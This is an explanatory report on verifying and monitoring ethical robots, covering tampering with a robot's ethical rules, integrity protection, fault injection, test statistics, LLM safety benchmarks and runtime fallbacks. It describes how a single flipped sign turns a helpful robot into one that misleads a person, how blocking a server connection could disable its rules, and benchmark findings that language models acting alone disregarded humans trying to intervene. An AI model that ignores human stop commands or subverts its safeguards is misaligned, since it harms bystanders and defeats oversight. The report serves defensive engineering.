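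The planner compares complete plans and lists each plan's possible outcomes with their probabilities. A theory objects to an outcome if another plan could have led to a better one and also had better prospects beforehand. The objection does not count if a higher-ranked theory prefers the plan that it criticises. If h is a possible course of events under plan π, the plan's non-acceptability is:

N(π) = Σ P(h) × (number of objections to h)

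The planner chooses a plan with the lowest score.

Suppose the hole robot uses two theories, welfare and duty. Welfare scores a bump at −4 and a fall at −10, and duty forbids touching anyone. If the person falls half the time when the robot stands still, the expected welfare score is −5 for standing still and −4 for stepping in. If welfare ranks first, standing still is objectionable whenever the person falls, so its non-acceptability is 0.5. Stepping in has a non-acceptability of 0, so the robot steps in. If duty ranks first, the robot stands still.

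With equal ranking, stepping in scores at least 1 because it always breaches duty, while standing still again scores 0.5. The robot therefore stands still, and would do so even if the person had a 90 per cent chance of falling. Equal ranking favours duty in this case, because a certain breach counts for more than a very likely fall.

Kolker and colleagues tested the planner on a dilemma about Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla, who may need it herself. When Hal's and Carla's welfare ranked equally, the planner chose theft, with a non-acceptability of 0.109. When Carla's welfare ranked first, Hal had to wait at home.

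Adding an absolute rule against stealing at the same rank did not change the choice of theft but raised the score to 0.237. The rule probably mattered less than duty does in the hole example because Hal may die or be arrested before he steals anything. With a rule that allowed theft with compensation, Hal left as much money as he could, and the score was 0.147. That run also ranked Carla's welfare below Hal's, so the lower score may not be due to the compensation alone.

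These calculations took less than a tenth of a second, but the model had only 286 combinations of state and time. The number of possible histories can grow exponentially, so the researchers recommend the planner for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny. The planner also treats its probabilities as exact. In the hole example with welfare ranked first, the robot intervenes only if the chance of a fall is above 40 per cent. If faulty perception leads it to estimate 30 per cent when the true figure is 50, it will stand still.

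### One changed line

An opponent could also attack the robot's rules. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2018) showed that this might require only a small change. The experiments were based on the shell game, in which a player guesses which cup hides a ball. Two positions on the floor of a 3 by 2.5 metre arena represented the cups. One NAO robot played a human who did not know which position was correct, and another played her assistant, who knew.

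The assistant could do nothing, walk to either position or point to either one. It predicted where each action would leave both players, then scored the results. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in an earlier version of *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, give the formula for a player's score:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

Here d is the player's final distance in metres from the wrong position. A player who ends up there scores about 0.08, while one who ends up a metre away scores almost 1. The assistant then worked out a total score for each action. The three experiments differed only in the line of code that did this:

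- **Helpful:** the total was the human's score. When she headed for the wrong position, the robot waved its arms and pointed to the correct one, and she changed course. When she was already going the right way, it left her alone.
- **Competitive:** the total was the robot's own score. It went to the correct position whatever she did, and got in her way if she was going there too.
- **Aggressive:** the total was the human's score with a minus sign in front. The robot pointed her to the wrong position if she was heading for the correct one, and did nothing if she was already making a mistake.

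The paper shows three repetitions of each situation. They demonstrate the change in behaviour, but the "human" was a robot programmed to follow the assistant's advice, so they do not measure how easily the aggressive robot would mislead a person.

Vanderelst and Winfield identify three ways real robots could go wrong like this. A manufacturer could build in unethical behaviour for profit, a user or engineer could choose bad settings, or a hacker could alter the rules, perhaps for a whole fleet of driverless cars. They conclude that, even with strong governance, these risks raise serious doubts about putting ethical decision-making into real safety-critical robots. In *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (Robohub, 2018), Winfield writes that two years earlier he had thought the benefits outweighed the risks.

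Robots without explicit ethics can also be hacked, but Vanderelst and Winfield argue that turning them into weapons is much harder. They think ethical robots are "uniquely vulnerable" because explicit rules concentrate control of the robot's behaviour in a few places. Their experiments do not test this comparison, because every version of the assistant had an ethical layer and the researchers had full access to its code. An ordinary robot that steers away from people might also become dangerous if someone reversed a sign in its steering program, though a robot that can predict how people will respond to advice could harm them in subtler ways.

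### Can integrity protection answer the objection?

One reply is that engineers can protect the rules from tampering by adding a digital signature to the decision program after verifying it. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The robot checks the signature before running the program, and the check fails if someone has altered the program, for example by inserting a minus sign. This also deals with a limit of verification, since a proof covers only the program that the engineers checked, not one that a hacker installs later.

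Concentrating the ethical rules in one place worries Vanderelst and Winfield, but it can also help here, because a short, separate program is easier to verify and inspect. The program's data needs protection too. In Bremner and colleagues' robot, for example, a distance threshold of zero would prevent every rescue even if the program were unchanged. Vanderelst and Winfield recommend having no ethical settings that users can adjust. If a robot needs such settings, engineers could restrict each one to a range and prove that the robot meets its requirements for every value in that range.

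Vanderelst and Winfield anticipated part of this reply. They suggest encrypting the rules or having the robot authenticate them through a secure server, but warn that determined hackers may steal the keys. A hacker with the signing key could make the robot accept an altered program. If a whole fleet relied on the same key, one theft could compromise every vehicle.

If a check fails in the 2018 proposal, the robot carries on without its ethical rules. An attacker could then disable the rules just by blocking the connection to the server, and the robot in the hole example would drive on while the person fell. In the 2016 version, a failed check disables the whole robot, so it can't attack anyone, but it can't help anyone either. In a mine, the connection might fail without any attack, so the robot should be able to check a signature without going online.

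Integrity protection does not help against a dishonest manufacturer, who can sign a harmful program. An independent body could verify the program and hold the signing key, but people would then have to trust that body. A signature also does not protect against false inputs, because an opponent can dazzle the camera without changing the program.

Engineers can include tampering in the model as another move for the opponent. If he can replace the rules, he can make the robot fail every time, however good its sensors are. If he needs a stolen key and k is the probability that he has one, the overall probability of failure in the 5 per cent example is at most:

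k + (1 − k) × 0.000125

To stay within the limit of 0.001, k must be no more than about 0.000875. Engineers can measure a camera's miss rate by repeated trials, but they cannot measure k that way, because k depends on who wants the key and how hard they try. A fleet of driverless cars is a much more attractive target than one robot beside a hole, so Vanderelst and Winfield's doubts are harder to dismiss for the cars.

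## Testing with injected faults and hostile inputs

The 5 per cent miss rate in these calculations was an assumption. For a real camera, engineers have to measure the rate by running the robot. Running it can also show that the model leaves something out. For example, a run on wet concrete might reveal that the wheels slip. A model checker searches every situation in its model of the hole robot, but it will never find a slip if nobody included slipping in the model.

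A test covers only the runs somebody makes, so it can't replace a proof. *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster, Western and colleagues, 2016) combines the two. In corroborative verification, engineers check the same requirement by proof, in simulation and in physical trials. If the results disagree, they look for a mistake in one of the models or in how the requirement was written. Fisher and colleagues list the same combination for remotely controlled inspection robots, and would also ask operators what the robots are like to use.

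### Three checks on a table leg

Webster and colleagues tried this on BERT 2, the upper half of a humanoid robot, which helps a person assemble a table. BERT 2 picks up a table leg, holds it out and says it is ready. The person replies, looks at the leg and pulls gently. The robot then checks the person's gaze, the position of their hand and the pressure on its own fingers, and lets go only if all three are right.

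BERT 2 has no ethical rules, so the study is about reliability. The main requirement was that at least 95 per cent of handovers succeed in a factory, or 60 per cent in a research laboratory. At first the three methods gave quite different answers:

| Method | First result | After corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Model checking with PRISM | almost 100% | 88.0% |
| Simulation | 80% of 100 runs | 87.8% of 500 runs |
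| Physical trials with ten volunteers | 88% of 100 runs | (unchanged) |

The PRISM model was too optimistic because it let the robot keep taking sensor readings for up to 100 seconds. Each reading had a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, but with so many readings, all three sensors almost always agreed in the end. The model treated errors as independent even when they had a shared cause. In the trials, the pressure sensor failed when a volunteer pulled more gently than usual, and repeating the reading during the same gentle pull doesn't help much. PRISM still calculated almost 100 per cent when measured error rates replaced the assumed ones. The result fell to 90.0 per cent only when the researchers allowed each sensor one reading per handover.

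The simulation overestimated how often the gripper would drop the leg. The simulated gripper dropped it in about 20 of 100 runs, because the simulator used placeholder values for properties such as the robot's materials and joint strength. The real gripper dropped the leg 3 times in 100 when the researchers tested it alone, and twice in the 100 trials with volunteers. The simulation was still useful, because it exposed a failure that nobody had considered when building the PRISM model.

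Comparing only the success rates would have hidden much of the difference between the simulated and physical robots. The simulated robot succeeded in 80 of 100 runs and the physical robot in 88, a gap that can easily arise by chance even if the true rates are equal. But the simulated robot failed by dropping the leg, while 10 of the 12 physical failures were sensor errors. The researchers found this by reviewing videos and logs of every failed handover.

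The corrected simulation also revealed a fault that the physical trials had missed. In one of the 500 runs, the program that plans the arm's movements did not respond in time, and the control program crashed because it had no instructions for that case. If the real robot crashed as often, there would be an 82 per cent chance of seeing no crash in 100 physical trials (0.998 to the power of 100). Webster and colleagues point out that the crash may never happen on the real robot, but more trials could not rule it out completely, so they added it to the PRISM model.

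### How much the agreement proves

The three final figures are within 0.2 percentage points of each other. This is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers had used the failure rates from the physical trials to correct both models. PRISM's final answer is simply the product of the chances that the pressure sensor, the location sensor, the gripper and the planning program all work:

0.929 × 0.969 × 0.98 × 0.998 = 0.880

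The first three numbers come from the 100 trials, so the product was bound to be close to the success rate in those trials. The agreement shows that the models now include the failures that occurred. To find out whether the models can predict anything, the researchers would need new trials, preferably with different people.

The failure rate could vary a lot from person to person. Eight of the ten volunteers had worked or studied in robotics, none had a disability that would affect the task, and all had practised until they succeeded three times in a row. Even in this group, two people accounted for 7 of the 12 failures. The robot might fail to let go almost every time for someone with weak hands who can only pull gently. If such people were rare, the average failure rate would barely change. Whoever approves the robot should therefore check which people it fails for, as well as how often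 it fails.

The requirement closest to an ethical one is that the robot must not hand over the leg if the person isn't ready, since a heavy object could fall on her. PRISM gave a probability of 1 that the robot meets this requirement, and the simulation recorded 53 passes and no failures. But no physical trial tested it, because every volunteer was ready every time.

The other two results are also weak. In the PRISM model, the person always does the right thing and the sensors never report her as ready when she is not. The person was also ready in every simulation run. The 53 passes match the 32 runs in which the pressure sensor wrongly reported a problem plus the 21 in which the location sensor did. The checking software defined "ready" by the sensor reports, so it apparently counted 53 refusals to serve a ready person as passes. Webster and colleagues acknowledge that this check covers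 only the control program and ignores sensor errors. A proper test would need people who look away or let go at the wrong moment, and probably a foam table leg to avoid injuries.

For other requirements, the physical trials were the best source. One limits the speed of the robot's hand when it is within 10 centimetres of the person. The PRISM model contained no distances, and in 500 simulations the two never came that close. In the trials they often did, and the robot met the limit in all 90 runs that gave a result. It did worse on a requirement to start at restricted speed, which it broke in 20 of 98 trials according to the table of results. (The text says 78, which is the number of passes in the table.)

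### Causing a fault on purpose

Some faults are too rare to wait for, so engineers cause them deliberately and observe what happens, a method called fault injection. *Formal Modelling and Runtime Verification of Autonomous Grasping for Active Debris Removal* (Farrell, Mavrakis and colleagues, 2022) describes its use on a robot arm designed to capture old rocket parts in orbit. The arm uses a depth camera to find a good place to grip a motor nozzle, closes its gripper there and pulls the nozzle towards the spacecraft.

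The researchers wrote 20 requirements. They used Dafny, a program verifier, to prove the requirements on choosing the grip, and built runtime monitors for eight requirements, including some they had also verified with Dafny. They ran the system in simulation and on a laboratory testbed with two robot arms. The monitors checked log files after each run, so they could detect a violation but not react to it.

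The researchers injected one fault, reducing the gripper's force from the intended 180 newtons to 40. The nozzle slipped out while the arm was pulling, and the monitors for grip force and pulling distance both reported violations. This shows that these two monitors can detect a fault that directly breaks their requirements, but not how the other six would perform or what would happen if the force reading were wrong. On the testbed, that reading came from the gripper's own motor current, so a faulty gripper might have reported a force it was not applying. Webster and colleagues' experiments had a similar weakness because they measured speed and distance with the robot's own sensors. They recommend independent sensors for real verification.

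Two requirements held in simulation and failed on the hardware:

- **Pulling distance:** the arm had to pull the target between 0.3 and 0.5 metres, but a safety mode on the real arm stopped it sooner. The researchers lowered the minimum to 0.2. (Their table gives these distances in metres, while the discussion gives them in centimetres.)
- **Grip force:** 180 newtons was the most the real gripper could produce, and it did not always reach it. The researchers changed the requirement to between 100 and 180 newtons, a range they based on experiments.

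After these changes, the robot met its requirements. Relaxing a requirement is reasonable if the weaker version still does the job, but that is a question of validation, which passing the weaker test doesn't settle. Suppose the hole robot has to reach a person within one second and the real motors need two. Engineers could change the limit to two seconds so that the robot passes, but a person walking at 1.4 metres a second would cover another 1.4 metres in the extra time.

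The debris robot also had to make contact only with a motionless target. It met this requirement because nobody moved the target in any run. In orbit, the target's stillness would be an assumption about the environment, and the researchers say a deployed system would need some way to check it.

Injected faults can help distinguish an ethical robot's bad decisions from bad information, provided the robot records its beliefs and choices as well as its movements. Suppose engineers freeze the hole robot's reading of the person's position while she walks towards the edge, and she falls. If the log shows that the robot believed she was standing safely two metres away, the sensing needs work. If the robot believed she was in danger and within reach but still drove on to its goal, the fault is in the governor.

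### Tests in mines and under water

A weak grip is easier to reproduce in a laboratory than the conditions in a mine. The mine drone that has to retrace its path after losing its signal belongs to the University of York's ASUMI project, and surveys newly dug corridors that are unsafe for people. Ryan (2024) mentions poor light and few distinctive landmarks, in addition to the lack of satellite positioning. *Towards Probabilistic Causal Discovery, Inference & Explanations for Autonomous Drones* (2023) adds wind from the ventilation system, and salt dust that affects both motors and sensors. The salt also shifts, so the route may look different when the drone returns.

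In *Taking humans out of harm's way*, Hodge, Lewinska and colleagues report that the project produced a testbed and a safety case for the return flight. The researchers flew a drone in the laboratory and used a simulator called Aloft, which models the mine, the drone's controls and obstacles such as people. They considered hazards ranging from flying too close to a wall to starting a fire or an explosion. The University of York's *Assuring the Safety of UAVs for Mine Inspection (ASUMI)* also counts failure to finish the mission as a hazard, because someone then has to recover the drone. Landing at the first sign of trouble may therefore endanger the person who has to fetch the drone, even if it is safe for the drone. At a related hackathon, the University of York had teams consider markers along the route and changes in how people work, as well as the drone itself.

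*SCALOFT* (2025) applies situation coverage to a mine drone. Situation coverage measures a set of tests by how many different kinds of situation it includes instead of by the number of runs. A thousand flights down the same empty, well-lit corridor would score worse than a much smaller set that varied the light, the dust and the position of people. This helps with harsh conditions that engineers can name, but not with unforeseen situations.

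Other teams have flown drones in real mines. *Robust Collision-free Lightweight Aerial Autonomy for Unknown Area Exploration* (2021) describes fully autonomous flights in three mines that the drone had no prior information about. One was dusty and at most 1.2 metres wide, and another was completely dark. In one flight, the drone covered about 72 metres in 50 seconds before turning back at its time limit. In another, it reached a dead end and returned to within about 0.2 metres of its starting point. *Safety Inspections and Gas Monitoring in Hazardous Mining Areas Shortly After Blasting* reports a drone that measured gas underground about 40 minutes after a real explosion, which its developers describe as the first fully autonomous mission of this kind. These flights show that drones can work in such places, but not how often they fail, and they are not evidence about York's drone, which has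 different hardware and software.

A workshop report by Farrell and colleagues describes an underwater vehicle that has to follow a pipe or cable along the seabed and avoid obstacles. It has no satellite positioning, so it uses sonar, and it has to cope with currents, limited communication and infrequent sensor updates. A neural network picks out the pipe in the sonar images. The vehicle's developers verified properties of the network and of parts of the control loop, and used simulation to check their models.

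They also used online reachability, in which software repeatedly calculates every position the vehicle could soon reach. For example, if a current of up to 0.2 metres a second could push the vehicle sideways for five seconds, the software would have to allow for one metre of drift in either direction. If an obstacle lies within that range, the vehicle can change course before it gets there. The calculation assumes a maximum current, so a stronger one could carry the vehicle outside the predicted range.

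The workshop report's summaries of the mine drone and the underwater vehicle give no failure rates. For the drone, Farrell and colleagues list the need for stronger evidence for harsh underground conditions as an open problem. For the underwater vehicle, the open problems are uncertainty about the environment and the vehicle's ability to observe only part of it. The evidence for both is therefore mainly about methods, and it would be too early to cite either as a robot that has passed its tests.

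### Letting software look for failures

Simulations take little enough effort to run that software can choose the tests. Webster and colleagues did this in two stages. One tool searched a simple model of the handover for a sequence of human actions that would make a particular requirement apply. Other software then filled in the details, such as how hard the person pulls, partly at random. Farrell and colleagues mention a fire-fighting drone whose developers generate tests by search and compare the drone's behaviour with its model's predictions.

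Unlike random testing, a failure search uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next test. Engineers define a score that shows how close the robot came to failing, and the software adjusts the test to bring the robot closer to failure. For the hole robot, the score could be the person's distance from the edge when the robot stopped her. Suppose she turns towards the hole when she is two metres away, and the robot stops her one metre from the edge. In the next run she turns a little later, and the robot stops her half a metre from the edge. Because the distance shrank, the software tries still later turns until it finds one that the robot cannot handle.

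The choice of score determines which failures the software finds. With a score based on distance from the hole, the search will mostly find cases in which the robot was too slow to reach someone. To find bad ethical choices, engineers could base the score on how much more harm results from the robot's action than from the best alternative. The search would then also find cases in which the robot intervenes needlessly and knocks over someone who was never going to fall.

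Engineers can't use the share of runs that fail as the failure rate in practice, because the software is designed to pick difficult cases. If 100 out of 1,000 searched runs end in a fall, that doesn't mean one visitor in ten will fall. Engineers can correct for this if they know how much more often the search picks each case than it would arise in practice. A failure in a case picked 50 times too often then counts as one fiftieth of a failure.

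A search that finds no failures doesn't prove that the robot is safe, because it may not have covered the dangerous situations. Any failures it does find may come from faults in the simulator. For example, a search of Webster and colleagues' first simulation would have found many ways to drop the table leg, but the real gripper would have held on in most of those cases. Engineers therefore need to try to reproduce the important failures on the real robot, with a mat in place of the hole.

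### What a clean record proves

Suppose the hole robot completes *n* independent test runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the probability of such a record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with the record, engineers set this probability to 5 per cent and solve for *p*:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The result is a 95 per cent upper bound. If the true rate were any higher, the chance of a clean record would have been less than 5 per cent.

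| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% |
| 300 | 0.99% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |

If a robot completes every test run without failing, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives an approximate upper limit on its failure rate, at 95% confidence. Supporting a limit of one failure in 1,000 runs therefore takes about 3,000 clean runs, and a limit ten times stricter takes about 30,000. If one run fails, supporting the one-in-1,000 limit takes about 4,740 runs in total. If engineers repair the fault, they have a new program, so strictly speaking they have to start counting again.

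BERT 2's gaze sensor made no errors in 98 handovers, and the researchers set its error rate to zero in the corrected PRISM model. They warn that such failures may be rare rather than absent. By the formula, the error rate could be as high as 3 per cent, which would reduce the success rate from 88 to about 85 per cent.

Engineers must also count only the runs that test the requirement. The limit for the hole robot was one failure in 1,000 dangerous approaches. If one visitor in 50 heads for the hole, 3,000 ordinary visits include only about 60 dangerous approaches. If the robot has no failures in those 60, the upper bound on its failure rate is still 4.9 per cent, nearly 50 times the limit. The other 2,940 visits are good evidence only that the robot rarely knocks over people who are in no danger. To test rescues against the limit, engineers would have to stage about 3,000 dangerous approaches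 or wait for some 150,000 visits.

All these bounds assume that the robot will meet the same mix of situations in use as in the tests. If engineers test only in daylight, but 5 per cent of approaches happen in the dark and the robot fails on all of them, the failure rate will be at least 5 per cent despite 3,000 clean runs. They could find these failures by testing in the dark too.

An adaptive opponent is harder to deal with, because he can change the mix of approaches after the tests are over. If the tests missed one bad approach, steering just 2 per cent of people along it would produce 20 times the permitted failures, and engineers can't predict from any number of test runs how often he will do so. They can invite people to attack the robot before it goes into service, but a failed attack shows only that those people didn't succeed with the time and access they had.

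### Robots that use language models

Some robots use a large language model to interpret instructions and plan actions. These models don't have a short list of rules that a model checker could search, so developers depend heavily on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test cases.

*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) covers 94 kinds of risk in 20 areas, including embodied AI safety, which concerns the risks that arise when AI-controlled robots interact with the physical world. The researchers tested 22 language models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini, Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen. Nearly all did well in the longest-established areas, such as refusing to help with crimes, but the risks were much higher in embodied safety and in tasks where the model acts by itself. Tong and colleagues suggest that developers have had more time to train models against the older risks.

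The Claude series ranked safest overall among 18 of the models, with DeepSeek and GPT models alongside or close behind. The ranking combines all 20 areas, so it doesn't show which model would be safest for a robot. A more directly relevant finding is that, in tasks where they acted by themselves, the models tended to fixate on their goal and disregard commands from humans trying to intervene. A hole robot with this tendency might keep driving while a bystander shouted at it to stop.

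Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) surveyed over 500 papers in *Safety in Embodied AI* and report that hostile inputs can defeat a robot's safeguards. Tests without such inputs are a poor guide to how well a model resists them. When Tong and colleagues repeated their tests under attack, the models' ranking changed considerably. Llama models that had looked robust on basic content safety became at least several times worse, while Claude models still performed well. A developer who chose a model by its ordinary score could therefore pick one that fails badly when someone tries to mislead it.

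ForesightSafety Bench tests language models, not physical robots, so its scores measure judgement. The same is true of ASIMOV, a Google DeepMind benchmark for what its developers call semantic safety, or understanding what makes an action dangerous in context. Models answer questions about risky everyday situations presented in words and images. Both benchmarks have the same limitation as the moral Turing test, because a good answer doesn't show that the robot would notice the danger or act in time. A model might correctly answer that the robot should step in front of someone about to fall into a hole. But if it needs four seconds to work that out, a person walking at 1.4 metres a second will have covered 5.6 metres before the robot starts to move.

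## Monitoring and fallback when conditions leave the tested range

Engineers cannot test the hole robot in every condition it will meet, but they can design it to detect when it has left the conditions their evidence covers and then switch to a safer behaviour they have prepared in advance.

### From a failed check to a fallback

Suppose the proof about the hole robot assumes that its sensors place a person within 10 centimetres of where she is. The robot cannot check this directly without her true position, but if its camera and range sensor are both this accurate, their readings can differ by at most 20 centimetres. A runtime monitor compares the readings twice a second. If they differ by 35 centimetres, at least one sensor is off by more than 10, and the proof is no longer a reason to trust the governor's choices. The monitor then switches the robot to a fallback, such as moving at half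 speed and calling out to anyone nearby. Once the readings have agreed for ten seconds, the robot returns to normal control. If they keep disagreeing, the robot asks a person to take over.

The ten-second wait keeps the robot from repeatedly starting and abandoning a rescue when a sensor cuts in and out every second.

This check can show that the assumption is false, but not that it is true. If someone has knocked the mast that carries both sensors, both readings may be wrong and still agree.

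Engineers can also monitor the requirements themselves, as they did with the grip force of the debris robot, but in a rescue this is often too late. Once a monitor detects that a person has fallen, the robot can no longer prevent the fall, whereas monitoring the assumptions may give a warning beforehand.

Handing control to a remote operator also takes time. If the operator needs five seconds to understand the scene, a person walking at 1.4 metres a second covers 7 metres before the operator acts. The robot therefore has to continue its fallback until the operator confirms that she has taken control.

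### Late alarms and false alarms

Suppose momentary noise alone gives each comparison a 1 per cent chance of exceeding the limit. The monitor makes 7,200 comparisons an hour, so it raises 72 false alarms an hour on average. Engineers can reduce false alarms by requiring several failed comparisons in a row, but the monitor then takes longer to detect a real fault.

| Failed comparisons required in a row | False alarms | Longest delay after a fault | Distance a person walks in that time |
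|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 an hour | 0.5 seconds | 0.7 metres |
| 2 | about 17 a day | 1 second | 1.4 metres |
| 3 | about one every six days | 1.5 seconds | 2.1 metres |

These figures assume that the noise is independent from one comparison to the next. If a low sun causes camera errors for minutes at a time, waiting for three failures removes hardly any false alarms.

If the monitor raises an alarm late, the governor stays in charge while it has wrong information. False alarms slow the robot down, so it may fail to reach someone it could have saved, and frequent ones tempt staff to switch the monitor off. A better fallback reduces the harm from a false alarm, so engineers should design the fallback before deciding how sensitive to make the monitor.

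### A simple controller that guards a complex one

The parts of a robot that engineers can't verify, such as a learned planner, are often what make it useful. In runtime assurance, engineers leave the planner unverified and add a simple controller and a switch that selects whether the planner or the controller drives the motors. They then have to verify only the controller and the switch.

For example, suppose a learned planner drives the hole robot at up to 1 metre per second, and the simple controller only brakes, slowing the robot by 1 metre per second every second. Stopping from full speed takes 1² / (2 × 1) = 0.5 metres. The switch checks the distance to the hole every half-second, and the robot can travel another 0.5 metres between checks. The switch should therefore apply the brakes whenever the robot is less than 1 metre from the edge. If the robot is further away, it will still have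 at least 0.5 metres left at the next check, which is enough to stop.

This argument holds however badly the planner drives, but it assumes that the brakes work, the robot cannot exceed 1 metre a second and the distance reading is correct.

Protecting the person in this way is harder. Suppose the robot needs one second to get in front of her. She walks 1.4 metres in that time and may walk another 0.7 metres before the next check, so the switch has to act when she is 2.1 metres from the edge. Many people who come that close will turn away by themselves, and the robot will get in their way unnecessarily.

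A guard can also adjust an action instead of replacing it. *Mechanical Conscience* criticises runtime assurance for intervening in an all-or-nothing way, and proposes a filter between the controller and the motors. In simplified notation, the filter picks the action u that minimises:

(u − u₀)² + ηΨ(u)

Here u₀ is the action the controller requested, Ψ measures how badly an action breaks the norms, and η sets how strongly the filter enforces them. Suppose the norm is a speed limit of 0.5 metres a second near people, and Ψ is the amount by which the robot exceeds it. The filter can then reduce the requested speed by at most η/2. With η = 1, it reduces a request of 1 metre a second to 0.5, which meets the limit, but it reduces a request of 2 metres a second only to 1.5. The worst requests therefore lead to the largest violations. Such a filter suits a norm like keeping a polite distance, but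 a limit that protects people from injury needs a firm switch.

### Enforcing SLEEC rules during operation

In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) present SLEEC@run.time, a system that applies SLEEC rules to a robot while it works. They wrote nine rules for their example, a humanoid care robot for people with diabetes in a rehabilitation centre. Four academic experts on SLEEC rules reviewed the nine rules and suggested changes.

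The system runs a continuous loop alongside the robot's own software:

- A monitor turns sensor data into conditions. For instance, a room at 26 degrees or more counts as too warm.
- An enforcer applies the rules to those conditions and works out what the robot must do.
- An executor translates this obligation into tasks. The robot's own software carries them out ahead of anything it had planned, once it is in a stable state in which it can safely change what it is doing.

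The enforcer runs the rules as an abstract state machine, a formal model that a computer can execute. This partly fixes a weakness in the earlier work on the hole robot, where the researchers proved theorems about a rewritten engine that the e-pucks never ran. Engineers can now check for contradictions in the same model that the enforcer uses to make decisions, and they can replace that model while the robot is running. The monitor and the executor are still ordinary programs that may contain mistakes.

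Under one rule for training, the robot shows the patient the next exercise after a minute's rest if she is not exercising. If she did fewer repetitions than expected, it encourages her instead. If it has already encouraged her, it asks how she wants to proceed. If the exercises have caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

The enforcer considers each exception only if all the earlier ones apply. If a patient completes her repetitions and then reports a strained muscle, the robot will show her the next exercise instead of calling a nurse. Similarly, the mealtime rule has an exception for patients at risk of dangerously low blood sugar, but the enforcer reaches it only if the patient is in REM sleep. De Sanctis and colleagues say that the order in the training rule is meant to keep the robot's response proportionate, and that its ordinary software should deal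 with severe physical problems. But the enforcer's tasks take precedence over that software's plans, so engineers would have to make sure that "show the next exercise" cannot displace a call for help.

The researchers tested the system on 750 cases with randomly generated conditions. A test program supplied these conditions in place of real sensors, and the enforcer produced the expected obligation every time. The researchers had worked out the expected obligations from the same reading of the rules, so the tests show that the software follows the rules as written but could not reveal that a rule fails an injured patient.

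The system is fast enough for most purposes. The robot received its obligation an average of 76 milliseconds after conditions changed. The longest delay was 104 milliseconds, in which a person walks about 15 centimetres. Evaluating the rules accounted for less than 2 milliseconds of the average delay, but evaluation time grows roughly with the square of the number of clauses. It took around 300 milliseconds with about 300 clauses, and 15 milliseconds for a rule set about the size of a published 39-rule set for a car.

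De Sanctis and colleagues also demonstrated the training rule on ARI, a real humanoid robot. That prototype does not yet implement time limits, so it could not carry out an instruction such as "wake the patient within five minutes, otherwise alert the nurse".

The system does not handle recovery from faults and relies on the robot to carry out each obligation. If the loudspeaker is broken, the enforcer can still order a warning, but nobody will hear it. In the 750 tests, the enforcer ran on a separate computer and communicated with the robot over Wi-Fi. The robot receives nothing when no rule applies, so it could not tell from silence alone whether the connection had failed. The enforcer could instead send a regular signal, with a fallback that starts when the signal stops.

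### Scoring a task by its description

Written rules cover only the conditions that somebody thought of. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, use a learned model instead. They trained a small language model on short descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. Given a description of a robot arm's next task, it estimates the probability p that the task is unsafe. The governor then calculates a risk score:

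R = 0.6p + 0.2U + 0.2V

U, the model's uncertainty, is 1 minus the larger of its two probabilities (safe and unsafe), and V is the variance of those probabilities. If R reaches a threshold, the arm moves to a safe pose; otherwise it does the task.

With only two classes, the extra terms U and V depend only on p, and R always rises with p. Comparing R with a threshold therefore gives the same decisions as comparing p alone with a suitable threshold. Two estimates with the same p are always equally uncertain, so the governor cannot use uncertainty to treat them differently.

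In 2,782 test cases, the model stopped about 22 per cent of the acceptable tasks (324 false alarms) and let through about 33 per cent of the unsafe ones (419 misses). A conservative safety filter, which is how Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut describe the governor, would have more false alarms and fewer misses. They also report signs of overfitting, with the model's error falling on the training examples and rising on new ones as training continued.

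These results are not directly comparable with the SLEEC enforcer's 750 out of 750, because the enforcer was given correct conditions and only had to apply rules to them. The learned governor has the harder job of judging situations nobody wrote a rule for. But it bases its judgement on text, so "pass the knife to the cook" gets the same score whether or not a child is standing between them. The researchers intend it to work alongside ordinary safety sensors and plan to add vision and distance sensing. So far they have tested it only in simulation.

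The governor also has only one fallback. A safe pose may be right for an arm that is about to do something dangerous, but if the arm is supporting a patient as she stands up, withdrawing it could make her fall.

### When stopping does harm

Most machines have a stop button because a stationary machine is usually less dangerous than a moving one. The hole robot is an exception, since a stopped robot lets the person walk into the hole. Where it stops can also matter, because a robot blocking a narrow path may force people to walk round it along the edge.

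Some robots do not stop when their power is cut. A two-legged robot stays upright because its motors constantly correct its balance, so if an emergency stop switches them off, it may fall on the person beside it. The robot needs a way to lower itself under control, such as crouching, and enough reserve power to finish the movement.

### Ranking the fallbacks and checking them

Since no single fallback suits every failure, designers have to rank the alternatives. Suppose the hole robot loses all its sensors just after it has detected someone nearby. Let q be the probability that she is walking towards the hole, and use the earlier scores of 10 for a fall and 4 for a collision. With illustrative success rates, the expected harm to her is as follows:

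- **Stand still:** 10q.
- **Stand still and call out:** 2q, if four people in five heed the warning.
- **Drive blindly into her likely path:** q + 1.2, if this prevents nine falls in ten but has a 30 per cent chance of causing a collision.

Calling out is better than standing still in silence whenever she might be in danger. It is also always better than driving blindly, because driving would be the better choice only if q exceeded 1.2, and a probability cannot exceed 1. But if the robot's voice has also failed and q is above about 13 per cent, driving blindly causes less expected harm than standing still, so a fixed rule that the robot must stop when it cannot see would be wrong by the designers' own scores. People might reasonably keep the rule anyway because they object to a robot that drives blindly. The stakeholders who settle the ethical rules should therefore also settle the ranking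 of fallbacks.

Engineers can verify the choice of fallback the same way they verify the governor's other choices. If the camera, range sensor, voice and wheels can each fail, there are 2⁴ = 16 combinations of working and broken parts. A model checker can confirm that in each combination the robot selects the highest-ranked fallback it can still perform. In the four combinations where both the voice and the wheels have failed, the robot can only stand still silently. Designers who discover this before the robot goes into service could add a flashing light with its own battery.

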